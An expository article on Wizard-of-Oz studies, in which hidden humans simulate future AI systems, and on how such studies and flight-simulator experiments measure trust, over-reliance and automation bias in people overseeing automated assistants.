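# Simulating future AI with hidden humans: studies of oversight and reliance

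## Hidden-human studies and the measurement of reliance

In a hidden-human study, which most researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz study, participants believe they are using an autonomous system while a concealed person operates all or part of it. That person is called the wizard, after the man behind the screen in L. Frank Baum's novel. *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (Schlögl, Doherty and Luz, 2024) describes the method as a well-established way to simulate how a future system would work and what using it would be like. The method is particularly useful when the real system would take a lot of engineering to build. Designers of language software were among the first to use it, and it has since spread to robots, cars and medical advice.

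Hidden-human studies let researchers observe how people use a machine before it is built. A designer cannot watch people talk to a machine that does not exist yet, and watching them talk to each other is no substitute because people address machines differently. *Design by simulation*, a section of the 1997 EAGLES handbook on spoken-language systems, calls this a vicious circle. The same problem arises in studying overseers, who decide whether to accept, correct or stop what an assistant does. Whether they check its work closely or approve it with little scrutiny depends partly on how often it errs, how sure it sounds and how fast it answers. Nobody can observe these effects before the assistant exists unless something stands in for it.

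### How a study runs

Researchers begin by preparing a task and a cover story. *Wizard of Oz Studies*, a 1993 paper by Dahlbäck, Jönsson and Ahrenberg from Linköping University in Sweden, recommends a scenario with a problem that participants need the system to solve, several routes to a good result and no single correct answer. If the instructions are too detailed, participants copy the experimenters' phrasing when they type. The EAGLES handbook gives the example of a caller who wants to meet Aunt Matilda off a flight from Hong Kong to London that evening and has to work out what to ask.

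The cover story shapes what participants believe they are dealing with, and it need not include an explicit lie. *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems* (Fraser and Gilbert, 1991) reports an experiment in which participants had to find flight information and were told nothing about the nature of the service. They concluded on their own that they were talking to a computer. *Pulling Back the Curtain on the Wizards of Oz* (Porcheron, Fischer and Reeves, 2020) describes how the researchers filmed themselves running a study in which 21 people gave spoken orders to a robot vacuum cleaner. They told participants that the robot was voice-controlled, while the wizard sat in the same room with a laptop, posing as an observer.

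The interface has to hide signs that a human is replying. Text needs few precautions, although it may help to display each reply a line at a time so that it does not appear at typing speed. Speech needs a synthesiser or a device that removes the natural intonation from the wizard's voice.

The wizard works behind the interface, following rules about what the system can understand and what it may say. For a simulated travel agency, Dahlbäck and colleagues put about 40 pages of prepared text into menus. Porcheron and colleagues used prepared sentences with gaps in them. When a participant told the robot to "move forward and clean", the wizard picked a sentence promising to clean some zone, typed "forward" into the gap, sent it to the speech synthesiser and turned to a tablet to start the robot. The spoken reply came about four seconds after the command. No set of rules covers every case. The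 original script did not treat "move" as a valid command, but when an earlier participant used it, the team decided on the spot to allow it and wrote the decision down so that later participants would get the same treatment.

Delay is a constant worry because people read and type more slowly than software. The Linköping wizards could immediately send "Wait..." while they searched the menus for an answer. Splitting the job can also help. The robot study in *Laying Down the Yellow Brick Road* (2017) had one wizard for the conversation and one for the driving, because a single wizard had struggled to do both in pilot trials.

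Wizards may also have to perform worse than they can. If the future system will mishear one word in twenty, the wizard should too, but the EAGLES handbook considers this almost impossible for a person to do at will. Software can generate the errors instead, as a control program did in the telephone experiments of *Dialogues for Telephone Services* (1991). The program also recorded the operator's keystrokes and their timing.

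Logs of that kind let experimenters check afterwards whether the wizard kept to the rules. The handbook recommends setting a tolerable margin of error beforehand and discarding any dialogue that exceeds it. Wizards need rehearsal to work this consistently, and for some applications the Linköping group ran 20 to 40 pilot sessions before they were satisfied.

In the debriefing, the last step, experimenters find out what participants believed and then tell them the truth. Dahlbäck and colleagues also offered to destroy the recorded dialogue. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) asked participants only how they thought the system worked technically, to avoid suggesting that a human was involved. Two coders, reading the answers separately, identified the same 13 people (10.4%) as having suspected a human, usually because of a typo or a slow reply. The study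 left those 13 out of the analysis. The Linköping group reported two suspicious participants in 60 dialogues, but in half of those dialogues the participants already knew that a person was answering, so the rate among people who could have been fooled is nearer one in fifteen.

### When the method is usable

The classic conditions for using the method come from Fraser and Gilbert's (1991) review, *Simulating speech systems*, and the EAGLES handbook spells them out. A person must be able to do what the future system would do, within a realistic time. The method therefore doesn't suit a system that will perform heavy database work, because no hidden human can keep up.

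The experimenters must also be able to specify in advance how the system will behave, often in more detail than its builders would need. For example, the wizard has to know which kinds of error to make as well as how often to make them. If the purpose of the study is to work out that specification, the handbook recommends working in rounds. The wizard behaves almost normally in the first round, and the results yield a rough specification that constrains the wizard in the next. Dahlbäck and colleagues, by contrast, did not ask their wizards to imitate any particular limitation. They argued that nobody could say with confidence what future systems would be unable to do, and that people are very bad at playing a limited agent consistently. Even without such limits, the wizard in their simulation of an advisory system gave different answers to similar questions, sometimes to the same user.

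Finally, participants have to believe that they are dealing with an AI. How hard it is to convince them depends on the medium and on how ready they are to believe that such a system could exist.

The first condition is hard to meet in research on oversight, because much of that research concerns assistants that will be better than their overseers, and perhaps better than any wizard. The capability gap is the difference in skill or knowledge between the assistant and the overseer on the task at hand. A wizard can make this gap only as large as the difference between the most capable person available and the participants.

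Fraser and Gilbert objected on ethical grounds to misleading participants about whom they were talking to. Dahlbäck and colleagues replied that participants cannot simply pretend that a known human is a machine, because people barely control some of the ways their language changes with the supposed listener, such as how often they use pronouns. They thought the deception did little harm if participants were properly debriefed, and none of their own participants had complained. Their argument is strongest for habits of speech, and applies to supervision only if people also check a machine's work differently from a person's. A study can test this by including a group who know they are dealing with a human. Most studies do not include such a group, according to *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* (2021), which simulated an assistant for programmers. The same paper suggests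 that the difference in behavior may shrink as assistants improve and people get used to them, which would weaken the case for deception.

### Hidden, declared and scripted assistants

Some studies use a declared stand-in instead of a hidden human. This is a person who plays the AI system with the participants' knowledge. The stand-in still provides human skill, which suits research on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check unaided. In debate, one such method, two experts argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge. In consultancy, a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. The judge must still tell good arguments from bad ones, even knowing that the experts are people.

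A scripted assistant is a simulated system whose outputs, including its errors, the experimenters fix in advance. Every participant sees the same mistakes at the same points, so differences in behaviour come from the participants or from whatever the experimenters varied. However, the assistant cannot respond to questions the experimenters did not anticipate.

Some studies fall between hidden-human and scripted-assistant designs. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an experiment on moral decisions, participants heard what they took to be an autonomous system giving its opinion in a robotic voice, while a concealed confederate played recordings in a fixed order. Because the confederate had nothing to decide, the results should be interpreted as responses to a scripted assistant. *On LLM Wizards* (2024) explores giving the role of the hidden human, or wizard, to a large language model,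 which can run far more sessions than a person can.

Researchers' reasons for using a wizard have also changed. Originally, the wizard was a temporary stand-in, and developers replaced the person's work with code piece by piece until no person was needed. *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable* (2026) argues that research on human-robot interaction has largely lost this purpose, and that wizards now cover for abilities that may be impossible to build. This criticism is strong when a study is supposed to show that a robot is feasible. Studies of overseers use the wizard more modestly, to find out what people do when an assistant behaves in a certain way, though the answer matters only if real assistants come to behave that way.

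### Trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the assistant will perform well, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the assistant's output. In *Trust in Automation*, a standard work on the subject, Lee and See (2004) distinguish two failures of reliance, which are misuse, or relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse, or rejecting what it can do. Most studies of AI advice now speak of over-reliance, which is accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Researchers measure over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs that the overseer rejects.

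A high trust rating does not necessarily mean over-reliance, even when the overseer cannot see errors by looking. For example, a lawyer who reads no Finnish might have an assistant translate a Finnish contract of 100 clauses, of which it gets 95 right. She rates her trust at six out of seven, which is reasonable, but she also pays a translator to check the clauses on money and liability, and this catches four of the five mistakes. She accepts one of the five mistakes, so her over-reliance is 20%. A colleague with the same contract rates his trust at three out of seven, but he has an hour until the deadline and uses the translation unchecked, so his over-reliance is 100%. Judging by their trust ratings alone, a researcher would wrongly conclude that she over-relies more than he does.

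Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand the automation, as is the case for the lawyers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, and that the relationship between trust and reliance is not linear.

If no translator is available, accepting all 100 clauses may be the best the first lawyer can do, yet her over-reliance is still 100%. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) avoids this result by comparing the advice with the answer the person would have reached alone. By that definition she is not over-relying, because alone she would have had no translation. The definition is fairer to the overseer, but it would make over-reliance disappear wherever the capability gap is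 wide, even though the wrong clauses would still be in the contract. The share of wrong outputs accepted is a better measure of what gets past the overseer, as long as it is not read as a measure of blame.

Automation bias is using a machine's output in place of one's own search for information. It leads to commission errors, in which people follow the machine when it is wrong, and omission errors, in which they miss problems it does not flag. For example, a pharmacist makes a commission error by withholding a safe drug because the software warned against it, and an omission error by dispensing a dangerous combination because no warning appeared. Some papers, including *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), treat automation bias and over-reliance as the same thing. The distinction is useful because a count of wrong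 recommendations accepted will not include omission errors unless the experimenters also count the assistant's silence as an output.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failure rate and the harm from a failure warrant. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always finds the error, while a missed error wastes five hours. If the system fails once in 50 cases, skipping a check wastes six minutes on average, so skipping is complacent. At one failure in 500, the average loss is only 36 seconds, and skipping is sensible. Checking less therefore doesn't prove complacency. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

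### A worked example

Suppose an adviser answers 100 two-choice questions and gets 80 right. The overseer sees every recommendation and accepts or rejects it. Because there are only two choices, rejecting a wrong recommendation means choosing the right answer.

| | Overseer accepts | Overseer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Adviser wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Over-reliance is 14 out of 20, or 70%, and under-reliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. The pair reach the right answer in 76 + 6 = 82 of the 100 cases, so their joint accuracy is 82%.

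The overseer let through most of the adviser's errors, but a report that gave only the joint accuracy would suggest that the human check works, because 82% beats the adviser's 80%. The overseer gained two points by correcting six errors and rejecting four right answers. A second overseer might accept 68 of the right answers and only 6 of the wrong ones. Joint accuracy would again be 82%, but over-reliance would be 30% and under-reliance 15%. If accepting a wrong answer means a patient gets the wrong drug and rejecting a right one means a second look, the second overseer is much safer, even though both have the same joint accuracy.

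The reason is visible in the formula. Write *p* for the share of cases in which the adviser is right, *o* for over-reliance and *u* for under-reliance:

joint accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*)

Over-reliance lowers joint accuracy in proportion to 1 − *p*, the adviser's error rate. In this example, ten extra points of over-reliance lower accuracy by two points. If the adviser were right 95% of the time, they would lower it by only half a point, and the first overseer, behaving as before, would score about 92%. Joint accuracy becomes a poorer measure of the person supervising the adviser as the adviser improves.

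Researchers still often measure accuracy. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured whether reliance was appropriate. Sixteen reported decision accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI.

The table does not show whether the adviser influenced the overseer, who may already have had the same answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments therefore had people answer, see the advice and then answer again. Suppose that our first overseer, working alone, would have been right on 56 of the 80 questions that the adviser got right and on 12 of the 20 that it got wrong, and never changes an answer that the adviser shares. Then 8 of the 14 wrong acceptances were mistakes that the overseer had already made, and in the other 6 the advice led the overseer to give up a correct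 answer.

This also changes what a percentage means. One formula for over-reliance that Raees and Papangelis list divides the number of correct answers that people gave up by the number of cases in which the person and the adviser initially disagreed. The overseer and the adviser disagreed 36 times (24 + 12), so over-reliance by this formula is 6 out of 36, or 17%. The figure in the table for the same person and decisions was 70%. Two studies' figures for "over-reliance" therefore cannot be compared without checking their denominators.

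People using real assistants rarely face a simple choice between accepting and rejecting an answer. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people write customer-support dialogues with the help of a language model, and found that participants often added the model's text to an answer of their own that was already correct, even when the two conflicted. For this kind of work, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how far the final text departs from the person's draft and recording whether people check anything. They suggest doing this in experiments with planted errors, which are mistakes that experimenters insert into an assistant's output to see whether the overseer catches them. Planted errors are hard to avoid when the assistant is good, because one that errs twice in 100 cases gives each overseer only two chances to over-rely, and the only possible scores are 0%, 50% and 100%. Experimenters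 can use a hidden human or a script to supply twenty errors instead.

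## Language assistants run by hidden people

### The listening typewriter

In the early 1980s, speech recognition was too unreliable for anyone to dictate a letter to a computer. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983) used a hidden typist to simulate a recogniser and test whether an imperfect one would still be useful. In their study, *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, office workers composed letters aloud and saw their words appear in front of them, as if a computer had recognised them.

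In *How experts dictate* (1978), John Gould of IBM found that experienced dictators got through routine letters about 20% faster than novices but were no faster with complex ones. He concluded that composing is the fundamental skill and that how the words are recorded matters less. This gave him some reason to hope that a machine that made people speak slowly might not hinder them much.

The experimenters had participants either pause after each word or speak words consecutively, and set the vocabulary at 1,000 words, 5,000 words or unlimited. They measured, among other things, how fast people composed and what they thought of the system. Gould and colleagues concluded that some versions could be at least as good as handwriting or ordinary dictation, even for first-time users. They also thought that a machine with a large vocabulary might be useful even if people had to pause between words.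 Pauses make speech much easier for a machine to recognise because they mark where each word begins and ends. None of the conditions varied how often the machine produced a wrong word, an error that an author has to find by rereading.

Murray, Arnott and colleagues at the University of Dundee repeated part of the work with a faster hidden operator in *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (1990). A typist on an ordinary keyboard cannot keep up with normal speech, so they used a machine-shorthand operator, who could take down up to 200 words a minute at about 95% accuracy. The extra speed did not help. In the first experiment, people composed only 7.9 words a minute, and 38% of the words they spoke reached the final document. In the second, 22 students composed 17.9 words a minute by hand and 10.9 by voice, which was about the same as Gould's inexperienced dictators.

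In the first experiment, the Dundee group told half the participants about the operator and let the other half believe that the system was automatic. Those who knew about the operator rated the system higher. Few researchers have tested the effect of the deception so directly, and the result suggests that people can like a simulated future machine more when they know a person is operating it than when they believe it is real.

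Correcting the text took most of the time. When 11 people composed documents by voice alone, they made an average of 43.9 edits per document, compared with 14.6 with a simple keyboard editor. Those who dictated first and edited afterwards spent about 5 minutes dictating and 17 minutes editing. In another experiment, five retired executives composed at an average of 4.6 words a minute over several sessions. Some tried to save time by sending editing commands without checking them, which produced new errors and slowed them further. Even so, the group's rating of the system rose from "a little better than writing" to "better than writing". Murray and colleagues, however, concluded that dictation by voice alone would probably be acceptable only where people had to keep their hands free.

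### How people took to real dictation

Meanwhile, IBM was building the kind of machine that Gould had favoured. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) describes a system that ran on a personal computer with extra processors and recognised separately spoken words in real time. IBM had recently expanded its vocabulary from 5,000 to 20,000 words.

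By the late 1990s people could buy software that recognised continuous speech. *Patterns of entry and correction in large vocabulary continuous speech recognition systems* (Karat et al., 1999) tested three such products with 24 first-time users and with four researchers who used them over ten sessions. *Speech Error Correction* (Larson and Mowatt, 2003) reports that, after corrections, people in these tests produced 13.6 words a minute when they first used speech and 32.5 with a keyboard. Extended use raised the speech figure to 25.1.

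These figures do not refute Gould's forecast, because it compared the listening typewriter with handwriting and ordinary dictation. By 1999 many office workers typed for themselves, so a new product had to be better than typing. Experimenters can use a hidden typist to imitate a future machine, but they can compare it only with the alternatives that exist at the time of the study.

The simulations were a better guide to how people would spend their time. In the Dundee experiment, editing took 17 of 22 minutes, or 77%. *Typist Experiment* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) cites two studies of real dictation in which users spent about 66% and 80% of their time correcting errors. The higher figure comes from blind people using mobile devices, who could enter text five times faster by voice than with a keyboard but found the editing frustrating. The unchecked commands in Dundee also had a counterpart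 in real products. According to Larson and Mowatt, 32% of corrections were for problems created by earlier correction attempts.

Speech did better on phones. Language Log's *Voice recognition for English and Mandarin typing revisited* quotes an experiment with the recogniser Deep Speech 2, in which people entered English three times as fast by voice as on a phone's miniature keyboard, with 20.4% fewer errors. The Dundee group had expected something close to this, since people often use phones when they cannot easily type. But Liu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that speech was still far less accepted than typing and that people usually went back to the keyboard to review and edit what they had said.

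Liu and colleagues suspected that hidden-human studies had missed part of the problem, because the experimenters decide what the machine can do and participants bring their own assumptions about what a computer will understand. They therefore used stand-ins whom participants knew to be human. Ten pairs of people took turns as author and typist, and the author had to describe a picture in 70 to 80 words that were good enough to publish. Besides taking dictation, the typists prevented errors, suggested ideas and sometimes made edits that nobody had asked for. Gould's study could not have shown that people might welcome this kind of help, because its typist had to behave like a speech recogniser. Such help also gives the author more to check, because an unrequested edit can change the meaning of a sentence that the machine transcribed correctly.

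### From hidden person to working program

J. F. Kelley, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University whose work Gould sponsored, was using a hidden person to help him build a machine while Gould was simulating one that did not yet exist. Kelley named the method "Wizard of Oz" around 1980. In the retrospective essay *Wizard of Oz (WoZ)*, he recalls sitting behind a curtain and giving "OZ" a second meaning, "Offline Zero", which he dropped after colleagues laughed at it. Randy Ford had earlier put an experimenter between user and computer in the same laboratory to compare spoken and typed language.

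Kelley's participants typed requests to a calendar program in ordinary English. At first the program couldn't interpret any requests, so Kelley interpreted them all himself. He then used what people had typed to write a dictionary and simple rules, so that the program could handle more requests without him. Suppose one participant typed "What have I got on Friday?" and another typed "Show me Friday". Once Kelley had added both phrases, the program could answer the next person who used either one.

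The program made two passes through each request, looking for key words and phrases. Kelley based this loosely on ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's parody of a psychotherapist, which produced its replies by matching words. The calendar program understood more than 90% of requests after only 16 experimental trials, and by then its dictionary had almost stopped growing. Kelley says that it far outperformed the more complex language systems of the time. Those systems had a harder job because they were not confined to calendars, but Kelley meant to build for a narrow task. Critics had asked whether it was practical to build a separate dictionary and grammar for every use, and Kelley had shown that doing so could take fairly little work.

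Commercial assistants later worked in much the same way. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* notes that the tools for adding abilities to Amazon's Alexa still required developers to supply examples of what users might say. Large language models have since made it unnecessary to collect phrases for each task. Kelley's main result was a recognition rate, which is useful for building a program but of little use for studying supervision. It does not measure, for example, whether a user would notice that the program had put a dentist's appointment on the wrong day.

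### The assistant described as a toddler

Kelley wanted to remove the hidden person as soon as possible, but Pranav Khadpe and colleagues chose to keep theirs. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, they studied how an assistant's description affects what people think of it, and they wanted results that would still hold as AI improved. The chatbots of 2020 performed too poorly for that, so the team hired five customer-support professionals through the freelancing site Upwork to play the assistant.

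Participants had to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris by chatting with what they believed was a bot. The wizards, who secretly wrote the bot's replies, searched a database of flights and hotels, kept their replies emotionally neutral and said when the database had no answer. They did not know how the experimenters had described the bot to each participant.

The descriptions varied in competence and warmth, which psychologists consider the two main dimensions on which people judge one another. Some participants read that the bot was modelled on a "toddler", which people rate as warm but not competent, and others on an "inexperienced teenager", which people rate low on both. The competent descriptions were a warm "trained professional travel assistant" and a cold "shrewd travel executive". A fifth group read no description. The analysis covered 140 people. Another 80 people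 each read one of the four descriptions and said whether they would try the bot, but did not use it.

| Average rating out of 5 | Low-competence descriptions | High-competence descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using the bot | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |
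| Interest in trying it (separate group) | 1.50 | 2.95 |

People were much more interested in trying a bot that sounded competent, but those who had used a bot liked it better if they had expected less of it. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to contrast, meaning that people judge an experience by how far it differs from what they expected. Usability ratings rose in both groups, so on that measure even the supposedly expert bot exceeded expectations, though by a smaller margin.

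In a follow-up with 120 people, intention to keep using the bot was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler and 3.35 when it was described as a trained professional. Differences among the other descriptions were not statistically significant, so the benefit came mainly from setting expectations extremely low. By contrast, people who expected a warm bot used more words (101 on average, against 82), chatted for about four minutes longer and were more willing to cooperate with it.

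The researchers then asked another 50 people to rate the published descriptions of five real chatbots. All five sounded highly competent, somewhere between a "recent graduate" and a "trained professional", and the researchers suggest that such descriptions make products more likely to fail. This is weak evidence, because a quality that all five shared cannot explain why some were received better than others. People liked Replika and Woebot but often treated Mitsuku as less than human. Microsoft's Xiaoice had millions of monthly users, but Microsoft withdrew Tay, which used the same underlying technology, after people set out to provoke it. Warmth may explain part of the difference, since Tay's description was very cold.

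Khadpe and colleagues say that users are less forgiving when a supposedly competent system makes mistakes, but they did not vary the mistakes. The chats lasted 15 to 20 minutes, and they did not test what happens when the assistant fails at the task or whether its description changes how trustworthy it seems. The ratings also do not show whether anyone checked the flights before choosing them.

### Help for programmers

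Programmers had more opportunity to check the assistant's answers because they had to use the answers in working code. For *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues*, Zachary Eberhart, Aakash Bansal and Collin McMillan hired 30 professional programmers to write software with an unfamiliar API (application programming interface), the set of functions through which a program uses existing code. Half used libssh, for secure connections between computers, and half used Allegro, for games and multimedia. They could ask for help by messaging Apiza, which the researchers described as an "advanced AI".

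Six programmers, including Eberhart, played Apiza. Like the participants, they didn't know the APIs beforehand, but they had a tool for searching the documentation and copying from it. Each session lasted about 90 minutes. Participants could look up general questions about C online, but the researchers withheld the official API documentation so that participants would have to ask Apiza.

Some programmers typed keywords, as they would into a search engine. Others expected much more. One asked whether a line using a variable he had named himself would behave as intended. Another asked about the word "buffer" in "that code sample" and expected Apiza to remember the example from its previous message. The wizards answered inconsistently. When three programmers opened with almost the same question about keyboard input, one received an extract from the documentation, another received the first of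 several functions they would need, and the third received a complete example. The same wizard gave two of those three replies.

Participants rated Apiza about 4 out of 5 for understanding them and about 2.8 for its pace. Success varied a lot with the task. All 14 people who submitted code for libssh tried the third task, which was to connect to a server, verify it and disconnect, but only three completed it. The researchers counted a task as complete if the programmer had used the API correctly, even if the program did not run. The study had no comparison group, so how much Apiza helped is unknown.

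The researchers' main product was the set of dialogues, in which they labelled the purpose of each message so that others could train an assistant on them. They believed that every kind of conversation would need its own dataset, because AI could not learn such a complex task without detailed, specific examples. That forecast was wrong, as developers built later coding assistants on general language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and code. The programmers' expectations were more accurate. Users of those assistants routinely ask for an example, follow up on it and have the assistant judge a piece of code.

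### Four weeks with Nova

The most recent of these studies, *From Chaos to Innovation* (Johnson, Becker and colleagues, 2026), used hidden people even though good language models existed. The researchers were designing a wellness assistant that both parents in a family would use in a single chat. They judged that the available models could not follow several people at once, and that one bad reply might ruin a family's relationship with the assistant. They recruited ten families, and nine completed four weeks of chatting with "Nova" on the messaging service Slack, including a one-hour session each week.

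Three researchers worked on each reply. One put the request to ChatGPT or Gemini, another edited the answer, and the third adapted it to what the family had said before and sent it. This took about a minute, and the researchers asked families to be patient with an evolving prototype. The language model did part of the job that a hidden person would otherwise have done alone. Two people reviewed every answer before a family saw it, so the hidden researchers were the overseers in this study, and the families had far fewer errors to catch than with an unedited model.

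One couple went from house-hunting to holiday plans to potty training in 20 minutes, with each parent raising different topics. A study of one person at a time would not have exposed this problem. In response, the product's engineers wrote software that sorts a conversation by topic, and the researchers and designers made a simple prototype of how it would look. The work led to four patent applications.

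The study's length also mattered. By the end of the second week, families were joking with Nova, calling it "he" or "she" and asking it about itself. In the fourth week, scheduling problems forced the team to change the people playing Nova. Families noticed the change in style, and some were concerned. Families may have become attached partly because people personalised the messages, so it is uncertain how much of that attachment would carry over to software. Their reaction is still informative, because a company can change an assistant's manner just as abruptly by replacing its model.

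The planned product would also refer families to a human expert when the AI reached its limits. Eight of the nine families never asked for a person unprompted, but in seven of nine cases they accepted when Nova offered one. Families said they would expect to pay an average of $82 a month for a service with human support and $37 for one without. The sample is tiny and the prices are hypothetical, but the results suggest that many users who would welcome a second opinion may never get one if they have to ask for it.

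Johnson and colleagues observed that families often credited Nova with intelligence or intentions even when its replies were inconsistent. They warn that such trust can be misplaced and that the same relationship might lead to dependency in other settings. They did not measure whether families followed bad advice.

### Why few of these studies measured oversight

Most of these researchers were deciding whether to build a system or collecting material to build one, so they could answer their questions with ratings and transcripts. For example, a company deciding whether to develop a listening typewriter needs to know whether people will use it, and a developer of a programming assistant needs to know what programmers will ask.

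The tasks also made over-reliance hard to measure. Open-ended scenarios like those Dahlbäck and colleagues recommended suit a study of dialogue, but measuring over-reliance requires knowing which outputs are wrong. A researcher can't judge a letter or advice about family life as right or wrong in this way without planting a definite error in it.

The early systems were also easier for their users to oversee. Dictating a letter involves no capability gap, because the user knows what she meant to say and can find the machine's mistakes by rereading. A programmer who asks which function opens a secure connection, however, may find a wrong answer just as plausible as the right one.

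Hidden people also have different weaknesses from the assistants that followed. The people playing Apiza and Nova were slow and tried to be right, whereas a language model can produce a fluent wrong answer in seconds. Fast answers make it much more tempting to skip checking. If an answer takes a minute to arrive, checking the documentation for another 30 seconds makes the whole process 50% longer. If it arrives in two seconds, the same check makes the process 16 times as long.

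The Apiza study came closest to testing whether programmers check an assistant's answers, but its rules barred them from looking up the API online, which was the best way to check. Some programmers asked Apiza for the official documentation anyway, and five broke the rules and searched online. *A Wizard of Oz Study Simulating API Usage Dialogues* treats those searches as departures from the instructions, but in a study of oversight they would have been among the most important results. If programmers had been allowed to use the documentation and Apiza's answers had included a few planted errors, the experiment could have shown how often programmers verified an answer before using it. That is closer to the question researchers later studied with data analysts and a simulated assistant.

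## Flight-simulator experiments on automation bias

Psychologists who study pilots could measure oversight directly, because every event in a simulated cockpit has a known correct response. They also had a practical reason to measure it, since by the 1990s computers planned fuel-efficient routes, monitored the engines and did much of the flying while the crew supervised. The experimenters scripted automated assistants to fail at planned points and counted how many of the failures people caught.

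### Constant and changing reliability

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine was supposed to detect malfunctions. They also had to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability (the share of malfunctions it detected) stayed high or stayed low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

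After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. Parasuraman and colleagues called this the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Some of the constant-reliability automation was consistently poor, so a good record may not fully explain why people missed more failures. Overseers have a reason to keep checking a machine if they have seen its performance change, and steady performance, whether good or bad, removes that reason.

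When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently regardless of how reliable the automation was, so they could evidently recognise a failure when they looked for one. When they also had to steer a plane and manage fuel, they had less attention to spare for a display that the computer was already monitoring.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Participants who had other tasks at the same time were less likely to catch the failure if it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. The design needs many participants, because each person yields only one catch or miss. But such rare failures are closer to real supervision, where weeks may pass before anything goes wrong.

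### Missed events and false instructions

The automation in these experiments failed by staying silent. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) also tested false instructions from the automation and included a group with no automated aid. Skitka describes the experiment in more detail in her final report to NASA, *Automation*.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always right. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, the students faced 100 events. The aid handled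 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a false instruction on the other six.

| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

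People with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while people without it missed 3% of the same events. An event counted as missed only if the person pressed nothing. People with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one person followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those who had it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but over all 100 events the aided group responded correctly to five more. Aided users responded correctly to about 11 more ordinary events, but they also missed about two more events and followed about four false instructions. The aid would be worth having if every event mattered equally, but it might not be if the unannounced events were the ones that could bring down a plane.

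Human oversight added very little to the aid's performance. The aid would have handled 88 events correctly if it had pressed the buttons itself, and people using it averaged 88.67. They corrected some of the aid's errors but also made mistakes on events that it had announced correctly.

The students over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that 82% of its instructions were correct, when 94% were. Those who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and those who thought it gave many bad instructions made fewer. In the second correlation, causation could run in either direction, since people who check more also notice more bad instructions.

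### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

Students in a psychology experiment have little at stake and little training, so professionals might do better. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested this in *Automation Bias* with pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the dials.

According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system gave a false fire warning, virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave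 the engine running.

The pilots may have been responding to the danger of a fire as well as to the authority of the computer. Skitka later gave students a written scenario in which a nuclear power plant's computer and gauges gave conflicting indications about whether to shut down the reactor. The students tended to follow whichever source indicated that they should act, and this tendency was about as strong for the gauges as for the computer. It was stronger when doing nothing carried a high risk. A pilot who sees a fire warning is in a similar position, because ignoring a real fire could be disastrous. Even so, the pilots had broken a rule they endorsed.

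Aviation Today describes another study in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. Both groups had the option of shutting it down, so the comparison helps to separate the computer's influence from pilots' general tendency to act.

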